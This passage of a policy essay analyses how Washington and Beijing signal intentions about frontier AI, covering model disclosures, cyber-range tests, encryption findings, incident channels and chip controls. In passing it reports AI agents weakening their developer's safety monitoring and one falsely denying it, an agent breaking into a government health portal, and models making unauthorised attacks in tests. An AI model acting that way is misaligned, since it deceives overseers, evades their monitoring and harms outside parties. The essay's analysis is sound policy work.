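Some problems would remain even with that many people. A promise not to use a system can suggest that the system exists, so the group that reads only the promise may raise its estimate of the rival's strength. Answers to the question about strength would show whether this happened. Chinese respondents may give the answers they think are politically safe. Because the United States is ahead in AI, Chinese respondents would learn from a US disclosure that their country was further behind than they thought, while Americans would learn from a Chinese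 disclosure that theirs had lost its lead. A difference between the two countries' responses could therefore come from who is ahead instead of from Chinese or American attitudes.

Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues found that presenting a scenario as openly hypothetical made little difference, but that adding context weakened the effects. A short survey text may therefore exaggerate the effect a disclosure would have amid a month of other news, so some respondents should get a longer version that includes some of that news.

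Former officials and intelligence analysts from both countries should take the same test, first alone and then in small teams that have to agree on advice. Few of them would be available, and with 60 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more between any two groups. Researchers could get more from a small sample by asking each person the same questions before and after the news, and by recording which arguments changed the advice.

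## What have Washington and Beijing signalled to each other about AI so far?

The United States has tried candour with China about a new technology before. In early 2014 Pentagon officials privately briefed Chinese military leaders on American doctrine for defending against cyberattacks and launching them. According to a *New York Times* report that April, the officials hoped to ease Chinese worries about a plan to more than triple the number of American cyber personnel, to 6,000 by the end of 2016. They also wanted China to give a similar briefing about its own units, but it had not done so by the time Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel visited Beijing that month.

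China had good reasons to stay quiet. A government can describe its doctrine without giving anything up, and American conduct gave China reason to doubt what Washington said. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents that showed extensive American hacking. In March 2014 newspapers reported that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Two months later the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies, and Beijing suspended a joint working group on cyber issues.

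A narrower deal did somewhat better. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. Obama had been preparing sanctions, so the agreement probably resulted more from pressure than from candour. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, but the decline had started before the two presidents met.

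### Companies that look like governments

In March 2016 the computer program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its maker, the London laboratory Google DeepMind, was not trying to send the Chinese armed forces a message, but they took notice. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power and saw private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's.

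They probably overestimated how closely Google worked with the Pentagon. In 2018 the company decided not to renew a contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested. But a military planner in Beijing could hardly assume that Google would stay reluctant during a war.

In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. AlphaGo may have strengthened the case for the plan, but Beijing had many other reasons to pursue AI, and the White House had published its own AI strategy the year before.

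If Chinese analysts still think this way, they will treat an announcement by an American laboratory as a disclosure by the US government. Beijing will then want reassurance about Washington's intentions, and the laboratory cannot give it.

Americans have reacted to Chinese companies in much the same way. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model, which came close to the best American models in mathematics and programming and which anybody could download. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. President Donald Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

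DeepSeek's release came with no message to Washington about China's intentions, so Americans interpreted it for themselves. Some concluded that limits on chip sales to China had failed. Others thought the limits needed tightening, because a company that could build such a model with few chips would build a better one with more.

### How Beijing responded to Mythos

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was closer to a planned disclosure. The company showed what the model could do but did not offer it to the general public. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks raised concern at high levels in both countries.

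The best evidence of how the Chinese government responded comes from people describing its plans, because officials said little in public. AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from July, lists what analysts thought Beijing wanted to discuss with Washington:

- Mythos itself
- how the United States would control the release of later models
- whether it would restrict Chinese *open-weight* models, which anybody can download and run

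One person familiar with the preparations said China wanted technical rather than political discussions. Chinese authorities were also considering limits on foreign access to the most powerful Chinese models, partly because of Mythos's hacking potential.

Beijing seems to have responded to Mythos with alarm, curiosity and imitation. This does not show whether Mythos made China speed up its programme. China was already trying to catch up, and a government that wanted to accelerate in secret would also have asked for technical talks.

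Anthropic's restrictions probably reassured Americans more than Chinese officials. Keeping a hacking tool from the public makes it harder for criminals to misuse. But Anthropic also bars Chinese-controlled companies from its models, so American companies could use Mythos to find and fix their own weaknesses but a Chinese bank could not. Limiting access can therefore leave a rival more exposed than giving everyone the model would.

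### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that he and Xi wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The two governments define strategic stability differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. A new Board of Trade would deal with "non-sensitive" goods, a category that appeared to exclude AI and advanced chips.

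The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. They took about four months to start. In an analysis published ten days after the visit, Chinese academics at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and thought the summit had led the two governments to treat the subject more pragmatically.

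Some Americans supported the talks for reasons that would have worried a Chinese reader. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who handled export controls in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue let the United States see China's successes and failures in AI. Without it, she said, Americans would be less able to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Khrushchev had objected to Open Skies over a similar worry.

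Relations over AI worsened before the talks began. On 8 September three US agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through *distillation*, which means training one model on the output of another. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that China called the accusation groundless. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay calling for a safety slowdown and warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. An analyst who regards American firms as part of the state could easily take this warning as official policy.

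The first dialogue took place anyway, when Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other about AI incidents that might threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Both men were mainly responsible for economic policy, so they discussed trade as well as AI.

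### The Washington summit and the incident channel

Xi and Trump met at the White House four days later. That morning, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. But Xi, standing next to him, said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that the American government was rejecting guardrails in public while its Treasury secretary proposed one in private.

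This makes American intentions harder to read. Beijing could conclude from Bessent that Washington wanted to manage the risks, or from Trump that it wanted no limits. Trump's stated reason, that he wanted to preserve American leadership, would not have comforted Chinese officials.

The two governments agreed to continue the AI dialogue in November, set up a channel for incidents, and sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than personal diplomacy between two leaders.

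Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, made the best case for the incident channel. Lim and Kok quote him as saying that the two sides need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities, without having to trust each other first. For example, if a runaway AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call from Washington might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. Such a break-in is plausible, because in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

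Previous direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An incident channel could fail in the same way, because a government that suspects an attack may not want to talk to the suspected attacker.

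### Two accounts of the same agreements

The governments have not described their agreements in the same words, and some of the differences matter.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House said both leaders had agreed to use | "AI", with respect for the American term |
| The September agreement | A Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents" | An AI Dialogue and a channel for "AI incidents" |
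| Human control, in November | No major military operation without human involvement | AI should always remain under human control |

The dispute over what to call AI looks trivial. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that the leaders had settled on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. Asked about this by a reporter, China's foreign ministry said it took the American position seriously and respected the wording, but its answer, republished in Yangcheng Pai's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), used the ordinary Chinese term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official statements side by side, and they are nearly identical apart from the name.

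But the American habit could cause confusion later, because elsewhere "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than people. If an American official warns Beijing of a "super intelligence incident", Chinese officials will need to know whether the official means a faulty chatbot or something that could change the balance of power.

The third difference, over military AI, is more serious. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and he called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged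 both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Yang and Wang's longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), doesn't mention them either, though it includes Trump's wish to cooperate on "super intelligence".

China may well have agreed to what Bessent described. Xi had already agreed with President Joe Biden in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a broader version of that agreement would fit his public remarks. Beijing may have preferred not to publish a military commitment. But because only Washington has described the pledge in detail, Beijing could later say that it agreed to something more general. By 28 November neither side had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

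Even a clear version of the pledge would protect a rival only from some dangers. It would make a machine less likely to start a war by itself, but it would not stop a president from ordering an AI system to disable the other country's power grid, because a human would have made that decision. An aggressive government wants control over its own weapons as much as a restrained one does, so agreeing to the pledge reveals very little about whether a government is aggressive.

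### Chips as a signal

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. When Bessent described the military pledge in an interview, he also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He saw no contradiction, because he said the pledge had "nothing to do with competition".

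Many arms agreements work that way. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 while both were building missiles. A Chinese official could accept Bessent's distinction and still conclude that Washington wanted help avoiding accidents but did not intend to give up any of its advantage. Looser chip limits had been one of Xi's main requests in September.

American chip policy has also changed direction often. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it allowed them again. It later permitted sales of the more powerful H200. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* counts this among several mutual steps to reduce tension. Washington also held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. By making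 these concessions, the American government lost some leverage and some support at home.

Washington's concessions on chip sales do not seem to have persuaded Chinese buyers to depend on American chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Because Washington can withdraw the concessions at any time, Beijing has good reason to prepare for losing them while they last.

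In the worked example from earlier, chip limits make racing less attractive to a rival but also make waiting look more dangerous. A rival with an exposure of 60 held back when it put the chance of aggression at 20%, because it expected to lose 12 by waiting and 15 by racing. Suppose new limits raise the expected loss from racing to 18 but also convince the rival that the chance of aggression is 45%. It now expects to lose 27 by waiting, so it races.

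The best argument for the limits is that they also make the race harder to win. If the rival loses 18 by racing and expects to lose 27 otherwise, it should race only if it thinks its chance of catching up is above two-thirds. A severe shortage of chips might push the chance below that. However, recent results could convince Chinese officials that they are catching up. In October, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year. Those scores leave out the stronger models that American laboratories keep to themselves, so Beijing may think the race is closer than it is.

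### China's own mixed signals

Chinese companies give away models that their American competitors would sell, which has made Chinese AI useful even to people with no particular sympathy for Beijing. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the United Nations Security Council in September that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his staff when they tried to use the models against the OpenAI agents' attack. They used an open Chinese model instead.

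Beijing presents China's open-weight releases as generosity. The releases can reassure the United States in one respect, because American researchers can download the models and test them. They also make it harder for China to keep the capability to itself. But companies that trail their competitors have commercial reasons to give their products away, and a country that releases good models could keep better ones for its armed forces. Criminals can also use the released models. For these reasons, Washington sees the releases as a security problem.

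China's governance proposals are similarly ambiguous. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and offered it to poorer countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that governments should not use safety as an excuse to deny others technology, which sounded like a criticism of American chip limits.

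Each side has tended to propose measures that favour it, as with the bank of nuclear material and the ban on atomic weapons proposed in 1953 and 1954. Slowing development at the frontier would help preserve the American lead, while sharing AI and loosening chip controls would help China close the gap. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that would keep it from catching up. A government planning to exploit a future lead would probably take this position, but so would one that fears being permanently weaker.

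Chinese authorities were also weighing limits on foreign access to Chinese AI in July, according to AsiaOne. An American official could see such limits as a responsible step that might help stop a dangerous model from spreading, as a sign that China now has AI worth guarding, or as a bargaining chip against American export controls. They may be all three, and any rules that China adopts will be better evidence than reports of what it is considering.

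The Chinese military's public statements have been friendly but general. On 2 and 3 November, officers from both countries met in Washington to discuss crisis communication and avoiding misjudgement (China's Ministry of National Defense, *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布*, 2026). At a press conference on 26 November, a reporter asked about an Australian think tank's finding that the gap between American and Chinese military power was the smallest ever. The spokesman, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, replied that China's policy was defensive and that it never engaged in an arms race with any country. He also promoted an air show where the air force would display more than 60 pieces of equipment (China's Ministry of National Defense, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录*, 2026). His denial offers little reassurance, because every government in an arms race tends to say that it is only looking after its own security.

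### What each side could reasonably conclude

Beijing could reasonably conclude that the United States means to stay ahead in AI, because US officials say so openly and their chip policy is consistent with it. It could also conclude that Washington is sincerely worried about accidents, criminals and misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which Washington would have little reason to offer if it dismissed the risks entirely.

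Beijing cannot tell how the United States would use a much larger lead. No American signal so far has limited that use, so Chinese planners have to guess from general behaviour. An example with invented numbers illustrates how little the recent signals help. Suppose Beijing starts with a 40% estimate that Washington is aggressive. It thinks 90% of restrained governments and 80% of aggressive ones would agree to an incident channel, since both kinds want to avoid accidents. The agreement lowers its estimate only to about 37%. If it thinks 60% of restrained governments and 90% of aggressive ones would tighten chip limits, the news from the Commerce Department then raises the estimate to about 47%.

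The result depends on the assumptions. Someone in Beijing who thought every American government would restrict chips, whatever its intentions, would learn nothing from the restrictions and stay at 37%. Chinese diplomats may be closer to this view than the military researchers who saw AlphaGo as American state power.

Washington could reasonably conclude that China wants to catch up, would like to avoid a crisis while doing so, and will not accept an agreement that keeps it in second place. Washington has less reason to conclude that China would be restrained if it took the lead. China is asking for openness and shared control while it is behind, when both would help it, and nobody has seen what it would ask for if it were ahead. The United States had the same difficulty judging China's cooperative behaviour in the early 2000s.

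The incident channel could eventually provide better evidence of each government's intentions than the summits have. Both governments gave up little by agreeing to it, but one that reported a serious failure of its own AI before the other side discovered it would reveal a weakness and invite criticism at home. A government that planned to use its AI against its rival would lose more by reporting, because the report would draw attention to what its systems could do. Both governments would learn something from whether the first such failure was reported promptly, reported late or revealed by a newspaper.

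## What could be disclosed about a frontier AI system, and to whom?

A government that wants its rival to know about a powerful AI system can choose what to reveal. It could reveal only that the system has achieved some result, how large its lead is, or how the system achieved the result. It could also explain what it allows the system to do, or admit where the system fails. These choices differ in how well they deter a rival, how much they frighten it and how much they help it catch up.

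| What the rival learns | Power to deter | Alarm | Help to the rival's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a result is possible | Moderate, if the rival believes it | High, because the rival has to guess the rest | Some, because it knows what to look for |
| How large the lead is | High | High, unless the figures also show limits | Little |
| How the system got the result | High, because the rival can check it | Depends on the result | Great if it covers how to build the system, much less otherwise |
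| What the system may do | Low | Lower only if the limits bind the government too | Little |
| Where the system fails | Lower than before | Less fear of attack, more fear of accidents | Some, because it can avoid the same mistakes |

In 2026, companies and governments made disclosures of all these kinds. Nobody addressed them to the Chinese government, but its officials could read them like anyone else.

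### A secret that officials half revealed

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, and did not name the systems affected. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

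Whitehouse also tried to reassure people. He said that they should not worry about their bank accounts and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". But reassuring one audience can easily alarm another. A Chinese official could take his comments to mean that only governments can exploit the weakness and that the NSA already knows what it is.

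The NSA also advised operators of sensitive American networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. Anybody can follow this advice, so in principle it protects Chinese networks too. But replacing encryption takes years. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and American agencies have until 2035 to finish. New encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later, and Beijing will assume that the NSA does the same.

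Recipients may also distrust the source of a disclosure. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes the NSA as an agency that many cryptographers regard as a malicious actor, even though it had provided the most useful technical information that week. Chinese officials have more reason than most to question whether an American spy agency's advice would make them safer.

Defensive advice may also help attackers. The NSA did not say any of the methods on its list were broken, but a rival might still start there. Suppose one of 50 possible targets is weak, and a rival's AI could examine 10 of them in a year. Choosing at random, it would have a 20% chance of examining the weak one. If the rival knew the weak one was on a list of 10, its AI would be certain to examine it.

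The partial disclosure also confused people at home, judging by the title of Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. According to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, OpenAI and Anthropic were still explaining on 6 December that their unpublished research posed no immediate threat to the public.

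Silence would not have prevented alarm, though. Rumours of a breakthrough had already spread the weekend before, even though no company had announced anything. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that some people thought an AI lab had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which could expose data protected by RSA, a widely used encryption method. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase had to tell its customers that no public information confirmed this. When many people already know part of a secret, a government should compare the effects of disclosure with those of the rumours that will circulate without it.

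### How far ahead?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave much clearer information on 1 December. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in, and then asked OpenAI's models to break into the network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
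|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures show a rival how quickly the capability is growing but do little to help it build a similar model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into an easier network. AISI's chief executive said he had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. A rival would probably find his surprise more worrying than the numbers, because it suggests well-informed outsiders can't predict the next jump.

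AISI also published the test's limits. It had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup mistake had given them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network while they attacked. A Chinese analyst therefore can't conclude from the test that GPT-6.2 Astra would get into a well-defended Chinese network, where people would notice and respond.

Figures that include failures are less likely to frighten a rival into assuming the worst. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 39% of the company's hard hacking challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Publishing only the results on the hard challenges would have made a more effective threat, but both sets of results would give a rival a better idea of how vulnerable it is.

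Measuring a lead also requires testing the rival's models. In an earlier comparison, AISI found that models anyone can download, many of them Chinese, were closer behind the best models in cyber tests than in 2025, when the gap was 6 to 10 months. It warned that they might not match the later jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The difference in ability can also grow while the lead in months stays the same. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes a commentator who said AISI now thought offensive ability was doubling every four months, twice as fast as before. At that rate, a rival eight months behind has a quarter of the leader's ability, compared with half at the old rate.

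A rival may still think it can close the gap. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and autonomy, even when developers don't train for it. A rival that believes this will expect to gain the skill by improving its models' general capabilities. Revealing a lead may be most dangerous when the lead looks both frightening and possible to close, as the earlier models of racing suggested.

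### Publishing the answer without the recipe

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on *lattice cryptography*, which protects data using hard math problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. One paper describes how a future quantum computer could attack the kind of problem that two American cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the other three strengthen the case for a slower kind of lattice encryption.

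The attack is important in theory but useless in practice. Both standards build their lattices from blocks of a fixed size. Anthropic showed that if designers made the blocks bigger, security against quantum computers would improve much more slowly than experts had believed. But the standards get extra security by adding more blocks of the same size. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far from feasible. However, CIRG expects the new attack to improve.

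Anthropic revealed how the attack works but not how to build an AI that could discover it. Mathematical results are unusually easy to disclose this way, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what found it. A rival can check the result and learn that an unreleased American model can do original cryptography, without learning how Anthropic trained it. The rival may then wonder what else the model has found.

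Anthropic had done something similar in July with HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, after sharing the attack with HAWK's designers in June. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company published two papers with materials for reproducing the results, and that no software in use had to change. Breaking a cryptographic scheme that nobody uses yet is a good way to demonstrate skill, because it puts nobody at greater immediate risk. A government could choose its demonstrations in the same way, although a rival would know that the same skill could work on schemes the rival already uses.

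The lattice papers also showed where the model had failed. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or in quantum attacks on the slower kind of lattice system. CIRG treated this as meaningful evidence that the slower kind is secure, and it urged AI labs to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put into each. For a worried rival, such a list would be more useful than a general promise, because it would show which defences still work. The rival would have to trust the lab not to leave out a success, but it could repeat some of the failed attacks with its own models.

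The lattice papers came closest of all these disclosures to combining a show of strength with help that anyone could use, including China. Their immediate effect was still mixed. Matishak and Martin describe a backlash from security experts, who pointed out that useful quantum computers were years away. No public evidence yet shows how the papers affected Chinese policy.

### Who may use it, and what it does wrong

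When Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April, it disclosed both the model's ability to attack and its own decision to put defenders first. OpenAI soon did much the same, and Computing reports that it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted experts. Defenders got time to repair their systems before criminals had similar tools. In June, DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) described British work on using frontier models to defend government networks.

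Beijing cannot learn from any of this what the US armed forces or the NSA may do with the models. The companies restricted their customers, but a rival worries mainly about the government, which may not be an ordinary customer. A rule about use would reassure China much more if it covered the US military and intelligence agencies, but the government, rather than the companies, would have to announce it.

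OpenAI has also disclosed failures, and by mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. ABC News reported two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. AISI, an outside tester, reported in September that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other organisations' software more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

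Admissions like these are easier to believe than boasts because they embarrass the company that makes them. They might persuade a rival that rushing is dangerous, and could help it recognise an accident and avoid retaliating. But an aggressive government could attack deliberately and use the same record to blame a runaway agent. A rival might also fear an American system more if it thinks the US government can't control it.

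OpenAI's handling of one incident caused problems beyond the incident itself. In June one of its agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia is friendly to the United States, but if a Chinese agency learned of a similar break-in only three months later, the Chinese government would be much less likely to believe that it was an accident.

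### Whom to tell

A public disclosure reaches everyone who might check it. It also pressures the rival's leaders, who may have to respond to avoid looking weak to their public, armed forces or allies. The Gilpatric speech of 1961 put Khrushchev in that position. A private briefing for the rival's government spares its leaders this pressure and gives them time to think.

However, a rival should trust a private promise less than a public one. Voters, allies and other governments may punish a president who breaks a public promise not to use an AI system against China. If he made the promise privately, only Beijing would know that he broke it, and he could deny having made it. An aggressive leader therefore has less to lose by making a private promise.

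The earlier example, in which the rival loses 15 by racing and its exposure is 60, can show both effects. Suppose a public promise lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of aggression to 20%, and a private one lowers it only to 30%. Suppose also that the rival's leaders lose 5 if everyone can see them failing to respond to a new capability. A public promise without a public demonstration would cause some speculation, so they might lose 2.

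| Who learns of the capability | Who hears the promise | Expected harm from waiting | Loss from looking weak | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Everyone | 12 | 5 | 17 | Races |
| The rival's government | The rival's government | 18 | 0 | 18 | Races |
| The rival's government | Everyone | 12 | 2 | 14 | Holds back |

With these numbers, the best approach is to reveal the capability privately and make the promise publicly. If the private promise were nearly as convincing as the public one, keeping both private would work too. And if voters care little about a promise to an adversary, as some of the earlier evidence suggested, making it public would add less.

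The bigger practical problem is that private briefings leak. By April 2014, the *New York Times* had reported on the Pentagon's private cyber briefing for Chinese officers. A leak brings back the public pressure, and the rival's leaders then also have to explain why they kept quiet.

A rival may suspect that a private demonstration is staged, since no outside expert can examine it. To address this, Chinese officials could bring their own simulated network and watch the American system attack it, so they would know that nobody had planted a weakness. But they might reveal something about how China protects its real networks, and they would learn something about how the American system attacks. Both governments might therefore prefer a third party to run the test.

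### Finding a referee

A trusted third party could confirm how strong a system is without revealing how it works. AISI already does something like this. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released the model, though AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not show how the public version behaves. AISI also published a report on unauthorised behaviour by an agent during its own testing, which is a good sign that it can be trusted in this role.

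Beijing would still have trouble accepting AISI as neutral, because it is part of the British government and Britain is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners. The NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy, and Whitehouse said it had learned of the secret encryption discovery from the United States through classified channels. AISI can reassure British companies and American allies, but a Chinese official would probably treat its findings as information from a rival government.

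CIRG looks more promising in some ways. Its 21 members come from universities, research institutions and industry in the United States, Europe and Asia, and serve in a personal capacity. It judged Anthropic's attack by the mathematics, which Chinese cryptographers could check for themselves. But a security engineer at Anthropic announced the group, though he said it was independent. Otto found nothing on its website about how it chooses what to review, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority.

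Independence is also hard to keep when the subject is secret. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know about the unpublished encryption research are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke. Such experts can advise the government that gave them the secret, but they can't tell a rival that its fears are exaggerated. A referee for Washington and Beijing would need permission from the start to publish agreed conclusions, including ones that embarrassed the side being tested. Scientists from both countries could sit on the panel, or a third country could host it.

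### When a company does the talking

Most disclosures about American AI come from companies rather than the government. Chinese military researchers have tended to treat those companies as an extension of the state, and recent events give that view some support. Anthropic shared its lattice papers with the US government on 16 November, two weeks before China could read them. It had also given the government advance copies of its July findings. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the government's encryption advice on 2 December, the day it came out (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

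There are good reasons for this cooperation, since a company that finds a weakness in widely used encryption should warn the people responsible for protecting it. But Chinese officials would see much the same sequence of events whether the US government wanted to repair the weakness or exploit it.

A company's promises cover only its own conduct. Anthropic can decide who gets access to its model, but it can't promise that the NSA won't use what it learned from a draft. CSET points out that companies and governments may also judge the drawbacks of a signal differently. A lab might advertise its model's hacking ability to impress customers without considering how a foreign general would react.

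CSET thinks that matching messages from public and private leaders can make commitments on AI more credible, and that contradictory messages can make them less credible. It recommends holding dialogues and exercises with both allies and competitors to learn how they interpret signals. An exercise could give Chinese participants an announcement like the one about Mythos Preview and ask who they think approved it. If most answered "the White House", American officials would know they needed to say something themselves.

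They would also need enough warning to decide what to say. Two weeks passed between Anthropic's private drafts and its publication, long enough to write a statement but probably not to settle a new rule for the armed forces. Washington would have to decide in advance what it was willing to promise and ask the labs to warn it before they revealed a major new capability. Such warnings would make the labs look even more like part of the state, so they would be worth requesting only if Washington had something to promise.

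## What restraint could accompany the disclosure, and how could it be checked?

A useful promise would require a small sacrifice from the US government if it means to leave China alone but a large one if it doesn't, or it would make an attack on China harder whatever Washington intends. Beijing would also need a way to check whether Washington was keeping the promise.

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) was an early search for such measures. It applied its four kinds of costly signal to military AI, "democratic" AI and companies' releases of language models. In one case, Anthropic held back its first Claude model until a competitor had released something similar, giving up a commercial lead to avoid speeding up the field. For governments, CSET suggested measures such as licensing AI algorithms and accounting for how data centres use their AI chips. Chip accounting has remained the most relevant,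 because many later schemes for checking AI agreements rely on it.

Patell and Guest offer a more detailed list, designed for a United States whose rivals fear domination.

### Orders, laws and pledges

The quickest measure is a presidential order limiting what the armed forces and intelligence agencies may do with AI. It might forbid attacks on Chinese nuclear command systems or power grids unless China attacked first. Obeying the order would deprive an aggressive government of its best weapon but take very little from a restrained one. But the president could quickly cancel it without telling anyone. Beijing couldn't check compliance either, because an AI attack needs so little computing power that inspectors couldn't find it in a country full of data centres. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, broke into AISI's simulated company network using a median of $168 of computing.

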